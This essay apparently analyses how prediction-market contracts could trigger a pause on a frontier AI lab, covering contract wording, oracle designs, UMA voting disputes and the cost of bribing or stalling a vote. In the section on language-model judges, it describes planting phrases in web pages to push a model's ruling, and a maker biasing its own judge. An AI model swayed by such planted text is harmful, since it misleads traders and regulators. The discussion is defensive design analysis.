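A drafter can go too far in the other direction, as the World Bank did with the $320 million of pandemic bonds it sold in 2017. Investors received high interest, and in return would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met written conditions. An outside modelling firm checked these conditions against the World Health Organization's reports. The conditions included numbers of deaths, spread to more than one country, continuing growth in cases and, for a coronavirus, a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

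An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The bonds paid nothing, because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country and only a few people died in Uganda. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the last condition for payment was not met until mid-April. By the time the bonds and some linked insurance contracts released about $196 million for 64 countries, the virus had already reached nearly all of them.

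The bonds worked well as contracts, because investors knew what they had agreed to and no committee had to decide what a pandemic was. But their conditions, though easy to check, were poor measures of how badly a country needed money. T could fail in the same way. Suppose its threshold required E to confirm a result in three rounds of tests, four weeks apart. The rule would be clear, but after the first alarming result Lab A would have eight more weeks to build the model that the pause was meant to prevent. The designer of a pause may have to accept a test that sometimes gives a false alarm, and make the first stage of the pause short enough to be tolerable when it does.

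### Redrafting contract T

Suppose the threshold concerns a model's ability to do AI research by itself, which could let it speed up the development of its successors. A careless draft of T might read, "Will Lab A's new model be capable of dangerous AI research by June 2027, according to evaluator E or credible reporting?"

Almost every phrase in it is open to argument. "New model" could exclude one that Lab A uses internally and never releases. "Capable" might mean that the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time. "Dangerous" is no better defined than "suit" was. "By June" could mean the beginning or the end of the month. The model might also pass a test in June that E doesn't announce until July, which would repeat the Strategy dispute. The words "or credible reporting" would let a newspaper story count even if it contradicted E's own finding.

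Abaluck requires every forecast to specify five components, in as much detail as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. In Abaluck's worked example, the conditioning event is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without certain safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people, the horizon is 1 June 2029, and the geographical scope is worldwide. The fifth component is the model's causal role. These components fit a disaster contract like H best, but they also reveal most of the gaps in T. In the redraft below, italics mark the phrases that somebody could still dispute.

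| Component | Redrafted term | Remaining argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning event | No government order has already stopped Lab A from developing *more powerful models*; if one has, the exchange refunds all trades | Does an order against a single project count? |
| Outcome and severity | E certifies that a model *completed* at least 60 of the 100 tasks in version 1.0 of E's research test, with one attempt at each | Does a correct result with a faulty explanation count? |
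| Horizon | E *finishes testing* by 30 June 2027 and publishes the result by 31 July 2027 | Has E finished if it repeats a task after a computer fault? |
| Scope | Any model that Lab A *trained*, released or not, in any country | Did Lab A train a model that it adapted from another company's? |
| Causal role | The model worked *without substantial human help* | How much help is substantial? |

Separate dates for the test and the announcement remove the ambiguity in the Strategy contract. The conditioning event specifies a government order because a looser phrase, such as "no pause has begun", would let Lab A cancel the market by announcing a two-week pause of its own. E can also drop the word "substantial" if every model gets the same written instructions and no human input after that. This rule is stricter than real research, where people help, so a model could fail the test and still be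 dangerous in practice.

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin and colleagues give four criteria for a workable contract. The first is verifiability, meaning that someone can check the outcome objectively. The redrafted T does well here because the oracle only has to read a certificate and a date, although it still relies on E to have run the tests properly. The second is stability, which requires that somebody keep publishing the underlying data and measuring it in the same way. Fradkin and colleagues say that anything relying on one company's voluntary disclosure fails. T would fail too if Lab A could stop giving models to E, so the law would have to require access. Fixing the test at version 1.0 stops E from making it easier or harder partway through the contract.

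Rewording T cannot make it pass their third test, robustness to gaming, while so much depends on one certificate. The fourth test is attention, since even a well-written contract is useless if nobody wants to trade it. A possible halt at a leading AI company would attract plenty of traders, but judging by Mahrous's figures, heavy trading and disputes tend to occur together.

Somebody will still find a case that the rules don't cover. Liu and colleagues recommend timely clarifications, and Polymarket's note on Strategy shows why the timing matters. T's rules should say who may clarify them and should forbid any change after E begins testing. They should also say what happens if E misses the July deadline. If the contract then settled no, Lab A would benefit from any delay it could cause, but if it settled yes, a computer failure at E could stop Lab A's work for six months. It would be better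 to keep the contract open and have the government bar Lab A from starting larger training runs until E publishes, so that delay hurts the company. A rival might then welcome a delay, but it would have less influence over the tests than Lab A does.

H pays if an AI-assisted incident kills at least 1,000 people, so somebody has to decide what "AI-assisted" means, and redrafting can't remove that problem. Abaluck's wording requires access to the model to be a "but-for or substantial contributing factor". A but-for factor is one without which the incident would not have happened. Suppose the attackers included a trained biologist, owned the standard textbooks, and asked Lab A's model for advice when an experiment failed. Without the model they might have given up, or they might have succeeded two months later. Nobody can rerun the attack to find out. Fradkin and colleagues reject a contract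 on whether AI will have "caused" sales of a breakfast cereal to double for the same reason. "Substantial contributing factor" avoids the need to prove that the attack would otherwise have failed, but it leaves open how large a contribution is enough.

The drafter could replace the phrase with something observable, such as an official inquiry finding that the attackers used an AI model while preparing the attack. That would be much easier to settle, but H would then pay even if the attackers had used the model only to translate a train timetable. Excluding that case requires somebody to judge how much the model helped.

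## Choose who settles the bets

Suppose evaluator E reports in July 2027 that Lab A's model completed 63 of the 100 tasks, three more than contract T requires. Somebody has to enter "yes" before the pause can begin, and Lab A would pay a great deal for a "no". The designer can give that job to the exchange's staff, a program that reads a data feed, the holders of a token, a named arbitrator or an AI model. All of them make honest mistakes, but with $2 billion at stake, it matters more who can pressure them and how.

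| Oracle | Who gives the final answer | How Lab A could press them |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange staff (Kalshi) | Employees, with a committee for ambiguous cases | Bribe or threaten a few people, offer the exchange business, or sue |
| Data feed (Chainlink) | A program that combines several reporters' figures | Distort the figure that all the reporters copy |
| Token vote (UMA, Augur) | Whoever holds enough tokens | Buy tokens, bribe large holders or sway the debate |
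| Bonded answers (Reality.eth) | The last person to post an unchallenged answer, or an arbitrator | Outbid the other side, then press the arbitrator |
| Language model | The model, as its developer and operator have set it up | Influence the developer or operator, or plant misleading documents |

### Staff, feeds and arbitrators

Kalshi's staff could read E's certificate and settle T in minutes. They work for a known, regulated company, which a trader who suspects foul play can sue. Liu and colleagues rate this kind of oracle as safe against mistakes and manipulation because the operator can correct a bad answer, but that holds only if the operator is honest. A few employees are also easy to find. Lab A might bribe one of them, or it might legally pressure the exchange by threatening to sue if T settles yes.

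The exchange has no stake in the pause and would reasonably want to avoid a lawsuit, so it might refund everyone instead of making a ruling, as Kalshi in effect did over Cardi B's performance. A refund on T would mean no pause, so cautious staff could give Lab A what it wants without anyone corrupting them. T's rules should therefore forbid refunds once E has certified a pass.

A data feed leaves less room for caution of that kind. Chainlink's feeds combine figures from several reporters, for example by taking the median. If nine reporters read E's score and one takes a bribe to enter 50 in place of 63, the median is still 63. According to Rahman and colleagues, the Associated Press has tried the simpler method of writing American election results onto the Ethereum blockchain itself. E could do the same with its score, and a program could check the score against the threshold of 60 and the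 dates against the deadlines.

No feed can interpret words like "AI-assisted", so contract H needs some other oracle, but the redrafted T depends on little more than a number and two dates. A feed leaves nobody to catch mistakes, though, so if E typed 36 instead of 63, the program would settle T as no. All nine reporters would also copy a false score, so Lab A would target E instead.

Rahman and colleagues also describe rules that settle a contract without an outside source, once its price has stayed above $0.99 for a set time. They consider such rules too fragile to use alone. Lab A could trade "no" shares with itself at $0.995 until the time was up.

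On Reality.eth, someone posts an answer with a bond, and anyone who disagrees can post a different answer with a bond at least twice as large. The last answer wins unless somebody pays to call in an arbitrator, whom the asker named in advance. Without the arbitrator, the richer side would usually win. Starting from $750, 21 doublings bring the bond to about $1.6 billion, which Lab A could just about justify and hardly any trader could match. The arbitrator is therefore the real oracle for a question as valuable as T, and Lab A could press the arbitrator in the same ways it could press an exchange's staff.

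### How a dispute reaches UMA's voters

Polymarket now uses two oracles. According to its documentation, contracts on whether a price will go up or down settle on an average price from Chainlink, and its other prediction markets settle through UMA. If T settled through UMA, E's certificate would set off the following steps.

1. **Proposal.** Somebody proposes yes and puts down a bond, typically $750. Polymarket's documentation allows anyone to do this, although UMA's voters approved a whitelist of proposers in August 2025, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports.
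2. **Challenge.** Anyone who disagrees has two hours to object. If nobody does, T settles yes, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Lab A objects and puts down $750 of its own.
3. **Second proposal.** On Polymarket, one challenge doesn't yet lead to a vote. Somebody proposes an answer again, with another two-hour window, and Lab A objects again.
4. **Debate.** For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and arguments in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service.
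5. **Secret vote.** Holders who have deposited (or "staked") UMA tokens have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote, which nobody else can read and which they can't change after voting closes.
6. **Reveal.** Voters have another 24 hours to open their votes.
7. **Count.** An answer wins if it has the support of at least 65% of all staked tokens.

Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days. Lab A has had to put down only $1,500 to reach a vote. Disputes are rare, but token holders voted on 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money. That is about 15 per two-day round, which leaves a voter little time to study each one. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes one of the latest cases, which concerns activity in digital wallets that a private company attributes to Bitcoin's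 anonymous inventor. Traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the contract as yes.

Slashing takes tokens from stakers who miss a vote or back the losing side and divides them among the winners. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the penalty was 0.1% per vote when the present system began in 2023. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens, and yes wins with 15 million while the rest vote no or don't vote. Those who didn't vote yes forfeit 5,000 tokens in total. A no-voter with 10,000 tokens loses 10, and a yes-voter with the same stake gains about 3.3. UMA also pays every staker a steady reward, and it set the penalty so that missing every vote would roughly cancel that reward.

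These are small sums. Liu and colleagues point out that a proportional penalty doesn't increase with the work a question requires, so it may be too small to make checking a hard one worthwhile. UMA also counts a vote as wrong if it differs from the majority, even if it is correct, so voters have to predict how others will vote. The truth is usually the safest prediction because it is the answer people are most likely to agree on when they can't confer. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point. The secret ballot helps by preventing voters from copying each other.

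UMA's main defence against deliberately false votes is to make stakers wait a week to withdraw their tokens. If holders of 65% of the stake voted falsely, UMA expects that the token's price would fall sharply in that week and cost them more than they could gain. Liu and colleagues object that this loss does not depend on what the attackers gain from a particular contract, and that none of it goes to the traders they cheated. Rahman and colleagues add that a fall in the token's price makes the next attack cheaper.

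Lab A might not need 65% of the stake to avoid a pause. If no answer reaches 65%, the question moves to the next round, and under the 2023 rules voters could delete it after it had moved four times. Holders of slightly more than 35% can therefore prevent any result, and so any pause, by not voting or by voting for a different answer. T's rules would have to cover this. The simplest way is to extend the ban on larger training runs, which already applies while everyone waits for E, until T has settled.

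### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025 UMA's voters settled a Polymarket contract in a way that contradicted the public evidence. The contract, which had about $7 million of trading, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments had not reached a qualifying agreement and the deadline had not passed, so the correct ruling, as Liu and colleagues explain, was that it was too early to settle. Somebody proposed yes anyway. Another participant challenged the proposal, and the question went to the token holders, who voted yes. The vote was final, so people who had correctly bet on no lost their money.

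Critics called this an attack, saying that a single large holder had cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the vote, to force a false answer. UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack. They pointed to evidence that no participant had made a large profit, as someone who corrupted the vote to win a bet should have.

The critics' figures can't fully explain the result. A quarter of the vote is well short of 65%, so holders of at least another 40% of the stake must also have chosen yes. Some may have misread the news. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may also be afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer early on. But UMA keeps votes sealed until voting closes, so smaller voters would have had to learn the large holders' views from the public debate or guess them. The penalty for voting against the majority is small, but a voter who expects to lose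 gains nothing by accepting it.

If this was herding, it is more worrying for T than a simple attack would be, because a convincing rumour that the largest holders favoured no might be enough to produce a no. Lab A could start such a rumour for almost nothing. DL News reports that some bettors already believe groups sway UMA's votes with coordinated arguments on Discord, although two people they accuse deny it.

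The evidence about profits is a fairly good defence in the Ukraine case but would be a very weak one in a dispute over T. Lab A would gain from avoiding the pause, not from any bet, so an investigator who searched the trading accounts for suspicious winnings would find nothing.

Augur, one of the first prediction markets on Ethereum, forks as a last resort when its token holders can't settle a dispute. It splits into separate copies, one for each answer, and holders must choose which copy to move their tokens to. Traders will presumably use the copy with the true answer, so tokens in the other should become almost worthless. Forking may protect traders, who can choose a copy, but the government can't pause Lab A in one copy and leave it running in the other. An official would have to decide which copy counts, which would make that official the oracle.

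### Who holds the votes

The cost of swaying a token vote depends partly on how many people an attacker has to persuade. In their survey, first posted in October 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that the top 13 controlled more than 65%. Figures reported by June 2026 also showed concentrated voting power. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets held more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes. Outlook Money reports more exactly that nine wallets cast roughly half of all the UMA votes in Polymarket disputes over three years.

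These figures measure slightly different things, but they all point to a very small group of voters. If 13 wallets agreed, they could settle T either way. Five could block a result if their share of the staked tokens is similar to their share of the votes. There may be even fewer people than wallets, since one person can own several, although one wallet can also hold tokens pooled by many people.

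Most of these holders are anonymous, which makes it harder for Lab A to threaten them. It also makes it harder for anyone else to find out whether they have taken Lab A's money, or whether Lab A is one of them. That tradeoff may be tolerable for an ordinary contract, but a government would surely want to know who had voted on a contract that can halt a company's main business.

Some voters also trade on the contracts they judge. A Wall Street Journal investigation of May 2026, summarised by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. Having an account is not in itself a conflict of interest, and a single voter with a stake may have too few tokens to change the result. But The Next Web notes that Polymarket keeps its contracts open for trading during a dispute, so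 a voter can decide how to vote, buy the matching shares and then vote.

Polymarket adopted this system in 2022 for legal reasons as well as because it expected accurate rulings. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), leaving disputes to outsiders strengthened its argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform, beyond the reach of the American regulator, the CFTC. The investor Nic Carter thinks Polymarket should take responsibility itself instead of leaving it to "mysterious, anonymous token holders". A market set up by a government to control AI would not need this legal argument, so it would lack one of the main reasons to let token holders vote on disputes.

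Whoever vets such a market should also ask who can overrule the normal oracle. Some of Polymarket's contracts belong to groups in which exactly one can settle yes, such as a group with one contract for each candidate in an election. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency mechanism that lets certain authorised accounts resolve these contracts. UMA also has an emergency procedure that bypasses its usual vote. Such powers are sensible, because someone must be able to fix the software when it fails, but Lab A could pressure the people who hold them just as it could pressure the voters.

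The oracle may also change while a contract is open. In the spring of 2026 The Paypers reported that a planned Polymarket token might replace the UMA vote. That hadn't happened by late November, when Polymarket's documentation still described UMA. T's rules should fix the oracle and its procedure for the life of the contract, so that nobody can switch to one that favors them after E has started testing.

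### How well language models settle contracts

A language model can read a contract's rules and the relevant news within seconds, at little cost. According to Kota, UMA already has an experimental bot that answers questions for about half a cent each. Kota's study is one of two from 2026 that measured how often models give the right ruling.

Kota took 1,189 questions from Kalshi contracts that closed after May 2025 and gave them to three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. For each question, a search engine found up to ten web pages published no later than one day after the contract's resolution date. All three models received the same pages and answered yes or no, with a confidence level and reasons. The best single model agreed with Kalshi's ruling 82.42% of the time. Combining the three models' votes, weighted by confidence, raised this only to 83.43%.

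If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote should have been about 91% accurate. But they often failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases. One contract asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The web pages implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no page explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota describes three other errors in detail, and in each the models also answered no when the correct answer was yes. Four examples can't establish a general tendency, but a judge that answers no whenever the documentation looks incomplete would benefit Lab A.

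The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but on only 58% of the 50 questions about companies. Across the whole sample, 59% of contracts settled as no, so somebody who answered no to every company question might have done about as well. T is a question about a company, though simpler than most of these.

In a second version, each model saw the other two's reasoning and could change its answer. Accuracy fell to 76.11%. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers, but by Kota's own count the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the gap must have existed before the models saw one another's arguments, so something else about the second version probably caused it.

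Agreement between models is more useful. When all three independently gave the same answer, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 58% when they split. When they agreed and were also confident, they were right 97.87% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the sample, and Kota proposes to settle them automatically and leave the rest to people. The confidence cutoff was set using the same questions, so accuracy may be slightly lower on new ones. About one ruling in 47 would still be false. An exchange might accept that error rate for tennis results, but a government could hardly accept it for T.

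*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on harder cases, 259 Polymarket contracts that had been disputed and had since settled. Each model judged each contract three times, and the majority answer counted as its ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the actual settlement in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. Two OpenAI models matched it in 78.38% and 71.43%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of contracts, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%.

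The researchers scored the models against UMA's result, which isn't always correct. A model that correctly answered "no" in the Ukraine minerals deal market would have been marked wrong. They also told the models to use only information from before the settlement, but a search engine could still return later news that reported the result.

Many of the contracts may not have been very contentious either. Wen and colleagues describe the typical history as a proposal, a challenge, a second proposal and then settlement. Under Polymarket's rules, a contract with that history never reaches the token holders. A good share of the 259 were therefore probably routine corrections, for example of answers proposed too early, and the study can't show how well the models would do on a dispute like the one over Zelensky's suit.

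All the models in both studies are more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. Better accuracy would reduce unintentional errors, but it would not remove the conflict of interest when a model's maker has a stake in the answer.

### If Lab A built the judge

Several of the models in these studies come from companies whose work a pause in AI development might stop. If T's oracle were Lab A's own model, Lab A would have trained it, and would write its standing instructions and decide when to update it. The company could make the model slightly less likely to rule that E had run a test properly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from ordinary caution. The bias might also be unintended, since a model trained on its maker's documents may reflect its maker's view of which capabilities are dangerous.

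Neither study tested for this. A designer could test for it by giving the model a set of invented certificates, then the same set with Lab A's name replaced by a rival's, and comparing the rulings. But matching rulings would be evidence about only that version of the model, and Lab A could release another the following week.

Using a rival's model instead reverses the incentive, because the rival would gain customers while Lab A made no progress. A panel might not balance these interests either. If it had one model from Lab A and two from rivals, two of the three makers would gain from a yes. Voting removes errors only if the models make them independently, and Kota's models shared most of their errors even though nobody had a motive to bias them.

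The designer could instead pick a model that anyone can download and run, and fix the exact version before trading begins. Traders could then run the model themselves to check that the operator had reported its ruling honestly. But Lab A could also download the model and try thousands of phrases until it found one that made the model answer no. If the model read ten web pages before ruling, as Kota's did, Lab A would have ten places to plant the phrase. The operator can keep web pages from influencing the ruling by showing the model only E's certificate.

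A short program can then compare 63 with 60, and an employee can check the result by eye, so a designer has no good reason to let a language model settle T. Models are more tempting for H, where somebody must decide whether AI was a "substantial contributing factor" in an attack that killed 1,000 people. If the attackers had used Lab A's model and the same model settled H, it would be judging its own part in the deaths. Named people should make that decision and publish their reasons. Lab A could pressure them too, but an investigator can examine their bank accounts and has no equally reliable way to check a model for a bias that its maker put there.

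## Calculate what a false settlement costs and what it earns

If token holders settle contract T, a designer can estimate whether buying the result would pay. Liu and colleagues provide a test. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false settlement, and α the corruption threshold, which is the share of voting weight needed to decide the answer. The voters' deposits on the contract must then be worth at least

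r = π / α.

Suppose T has open interest of $20 million, voters have staked $40 million on it, and an answer needs 65% of the stake, as at UMA. An attacker then needs $26 million of the stake to control the result. If only bettors gain from a false result, π is $20 million and r is $30.8 million. T passes, because the attacker would lose $26 million to gain $20 million.

The formula divides by α because attackers risk only the deposits they vote with. If voters had staked $20 million, control would take $13 million, and attackers who lost that to gain $20 million would make a $7 million profit. With $30.8 million staked, control would take about $20 million, so they would make no profit.

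### Who takes the attackers' deposits?

The test assumes that people who vote for a false answer lose everything they staked on it. UMA slashes only the losing side, so people who vote falsely and win are not penalized. If holders of 65% of T's stake did this, the other 35% would forfeit 0.1% of their $14 million, or $14,000, to the attackers. Buterin (2015) makes the general point in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attack costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed.

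Liu and colleagues therefore add a review after the vote. The voters' deposits stay locked for a while, 48 hours in their simulation, and anybody can post a bond and appeal to a trusted authority. If the authority finds the answer false, it confiscates the deposits of those who voted for it and compensates the traders who lost money as a result. The security proof assumes that somebody appeals every false result and that the authority always rules correctly.

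For T to be safe even from bettors, the review has to catch false votes at least 77% of the time. If it caught them only half the time, attackers could expect to lose $13 million, less than the $20 million they stood to gain.

The review also leaves the settlement in place. That may be acceptable in an ordinary market, where compensation can make up for a wrong payout. But if voters falsely settled T as no, Lab A would avoid the pause even if the reviewer confiscated all $26 million. A government could make the pause depend on the reviewer's finding instead, but the reviewer would then be the real oracle.

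Contracts that are safe individually may be unsafe together if the same deposits support them. Suppose voters used their $40 million to settle both T and another contract of the same size. Each needs $30.8 million in deposits, so each would pass the test on its own. But attackers who corrupted both would gain $40 million and could lose their $26 million only once. Liu and colleagues' full test prevents this by also limiting the total burden on each voter's deposit. With $40 million staked and a 65% threshold, the total open interest of all contracts in one round of voting can't safely exceed $26 million.

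### How much UMA's deposits could cover

Liu and colleagues applied the test to 3,029 Polymarket contracts that traders had challenged before June 2026. They used each contract's open interest at the time of the challenge as π, and valued UMA's staked tokens at that day's price. For 24 of the contracts, or 0.8%, r exceeded the total that UMA's voters had staked. The other 3,005 had enough stake, but would have been secure only with the review that UMA lacks.

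In a second simulation, the researchers compared UMA's past deposits with an imaginary contract that had $5 million of open interest. On some dates the deposits were too small, at less than $7.7 million. They link this to a decline in the stake's dollar value after 2025.

The token has since fallen further, to a record low of about $0.205 on 4 December 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *UMA price*. All the tokens in circulation were then worth $18.9 million, about half the $36.1 million that CryptoSlate gave for 23 June. Even counting tokens not yet in circulation, the total was $27.1 million, which is less than the $40 million staked on T, so the $40 million figure favors UMA.

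We can roughly estimate the real figure from the Ukraine minerals vote, in which 5 million tokens made up about a quarter of the votes, so about 20 million took part. If 20 million tokens still take part, they are now worth about $4.1 million, and the 65% needed for control is worth about $2.7 million. T would fail the test on its open interest alone.

Paying honest voters to take part is a much smaller problem. In the simulation, 99% of the contracts with enough stake needed rewards of no more than about $480 each, even when an average voter took 20 minutes to check the answer. One forfeited $750 bond would cover the rewards for any one of those contracts.

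### Add Lab A's $2 billion

Open interest is a sensible estimate of π in an ordinary market. As Rahman and colleagues explain, every dollar a winner receives comes either from a losing trader or from a limited fund set aside before trading begins. After E certified a pass, someone could buy "no" contracts for a cent each, then corrupt the vote and collect a dollar on each. But all the bettors together could not gain more than the $20 million at stake.

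Lab A's $2 billion would come from its business, so the open interest doesn't limit it. The formula still works if π includes this outside gain. Liu and colleagues allow that voters may have outside interests in a result, but they estimated π from trading data, which can't show those interests.

| | Bettors only | Bettors and Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false no (π) | $20 million | $2.02 billion |
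| Stake required (r) | $30.8 million | $3.11 billion |
| Stake committed | $40 million | $40 million |
| Loss if the review works perfectly | $26 million | $26 million |
| Attackers' net result | $6 million loss | $1.99 billion gain |

With Lab A included, T needs about 78 times the stake it has. Without Lab A, it passes by $6 million. If the cost of a six-month pause builds up evenly, Lab A loses about $11 million a day, so a pause of just over half a day would use up that margin.

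In theory, more deposits could close the gap. The government might require voters to deposit dollars instead of a thinly traded token, but somebody would have to provide $3.11 billion. At 4% interest, keeping that much available for a year would cost about $124 million. Liu and colleagues would send a contract directly to the trusted reviewer if it needs more stake than the whole system has. Under that rule, T would never reach the token holders, and Lab A would target the reviewer instead.

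The $2 billion is small compared with the revenue of the leading AI companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so $2 billion is about nine days' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion in September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

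Revenue overstates profit, and a company could keep selling its existing models during a pause on developing more powerful ones. But it would still have to pay for computers it had ordered to train new models. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $54 billion every six months. A pause that left 4% of what that $54 billion buys unused would waste roughly $2 billion.

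There is already some evidence that fear of such orders could influence a company's plans. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the American government, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. A similar order could cost OpenAI billions in revenue.

### Stalling costs less than winning

Lab A may not need the question to settle as "no", since holders of slightly more than 35% of the stake, or $14 million, can block any result. If they block it by not voting, a reviewer who confiscates deposits for false votes will have no false vote to punish.

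UMA's penalty for missing a vote would cost the blockers only $14,000 a round, or $56,000 if it applied in all four rounds before voters could delete the question. If deletion meant no pause, Lab A would save $2 billion. If the reviewer could confiscate the blockers' deposits too, the stake needed to deter them would be $2 billion divided by 0.35, or $5.7 billion, even more than the stake needed to deter a false no.

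Raising the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to force an answer but easier to block one, and lowering it does the reverse. At 80%, an attacker would need $32 million of the stake to force an answer and slightly more than $8 million to block one.

The ban on larger training runs until T settles would remove most of Lab A's reward for stalling, but it would also let a rival delay Lab A by controlling the same $14 million of votes. T's rules should therefore set a date after which a named official must decide the outcome, although both companies could then lobby that official.

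### Who would pay for a false yes?

A false yes is a danger as well as a false no, because other parties would profit if T settled yes when E's tests had found no dangerous capability.

| Party | False result it might want | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A, its investors and suppliers | No | Continued development, a higher share price, more orders |
| Rival AI company | Usually yes | Customers and time to catch up |
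| Short seller | Yes | Profit from a fall in Lab A's shares |
| Campaigner for a pause | Yes | A pause they believe will prevent harm |
| Foreign state | Yes, if it competes with Lab A; no, if it depends on its models | Time for its own companies, or continued access |

If Lab A's customers and delays were worth even $200 million to a rival, a tenth of what the pause costs Lab A, r would be $338 million, more than eight times T's stake. Some rivals might still prefer a no, because a rule that stops Lab A this year could stop them next year.

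A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. Traders can now do this with a leading AI company, because Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It ended its first day worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

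Suppose Lab A is worth the same amount and a false yes would lower its share price by 5%. Someone who had shorted $520 million of its shares would make $26 million, enough to cover the loss of all the deposits needed to control the vote. That position is 0.04% of the company's value. If they also won the whole $20 million in bets, a $120 million short position would be enough.

Foreign governments could have a larger interest. Linthicum also suggested that orders against American AI companies might encourage foreign customers to look elsewhere. A government that wanted those customers for its own companies could easily afford $26 million.

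The formula fits campaigners worst because it assumes that attackers want to make money. Someone who believes that Lab A's next model could kill thousands of people might willingly lose a large deposit to stop it. More stake would still make control too expensive for many campaigners, but it could not make the attack irrational for them.

A designer has to calculate π separately for each false answer, by adding the gains of everyone who could cooperate to obtain it, and use the larger total. Opposing interests don't cancel out, because only one of the two answers is false in any given case. If E's model completes 63 tasks, the danger comes from those who want a no, and if it completes 57, it comes from those who want a yes.

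### A bribe that may cost nothing

Lab A can also influence a vote without owning any tokens, by promising bribes to the people who do. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explains a third kind, devised by Andrew Miller that year, which pays only if the attack fails.

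He starts with a vote in which everyone in the majority earns a reward, P, and everyone else earns nothing. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and Lab A promises that if yes wins, it will pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to everyone who voted no. If no wins, it will pay nothing.

| What most others vote | You vote yes | You vote no, without the bribe | You vote no, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
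| Yes | P | 0 | P + ε |
| No | 0 | P | P |

If P is $10 and ε is $1, a voter who expects yes to win can earn $10 by voting yes or $11 by voting no. If she expects no to win, she can earn nothing by voting yes or $10 by voting no. She earns more by voting no in both cases. If the voters care only about money, they all vote no, and Lab A owes them nothing. The bribe works even if every voter expects it to fail, because Lab A has promised to cover what they would lose by voting no.

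UMA's small penalties would make this promise very cheap to offer. If a voter with $1 million staked votes no and yes wins, she loses $1,000 and misses out on a share of the losing side's penalties, worth at most about $540. If she weighed only those penalties and gains, $1,600 would be enough to persuade her. Yes can't win if more than $14 million of the stake is voted against it, so Lab A would owe at most about $22,400 if it lost the vote.

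Voters have to believe that Lab A would pay. To convince them, it could rely on its reputation, a trusted intermediary, or an Ethereum program that holds the money and releases it automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes working programs for bribing Ethereum's validators, the computer operators who confirm its transactions. One program pays validators to leave, which increases the attacker's share of the remaining stake. The optimal bribe is about $34,000 per validator. UMA's voters do a different job, but a briber could use the same kind of automatic payment.

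One of several defences Buterin considers, which he credits to Paul Sztorc, requires large deposits and takes more from the losing side when the vote is closer. A briber must then promise more than a voter's deposit, instead of slightly more than a small reward. This would stop a briber who couldn't raise the money, but Lab A could guarantee T's entire $40 million, and it would still pay nothing if it won the vote.

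Another defence has each vote decide whom to reward in the previous one, with no final vote. In principle, the attacker then has to corrupt every future vote. But if voters expect the attacker to buy one distant vote outright, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the earlier ones. Buterin also considers an agreement in which slightly more than half the voters tell the truth while the rest vote falsely to collect the bribe. The group would do well, but the agreement would probably collapse because each truthful voter could earn more by voting falsely.

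Liu and colleagues' review is more effective because it punishes people who vote for a false outcome even when they win the vote. A promise from Lab A to pay voters only if the attack failed would no longer be enough. Lab A would have to compensate the winning voters for at least $26 million in confiscated deposits. This would deter bettors who stood to gain only $20 million, but Lab A would still net almost $2 billion.

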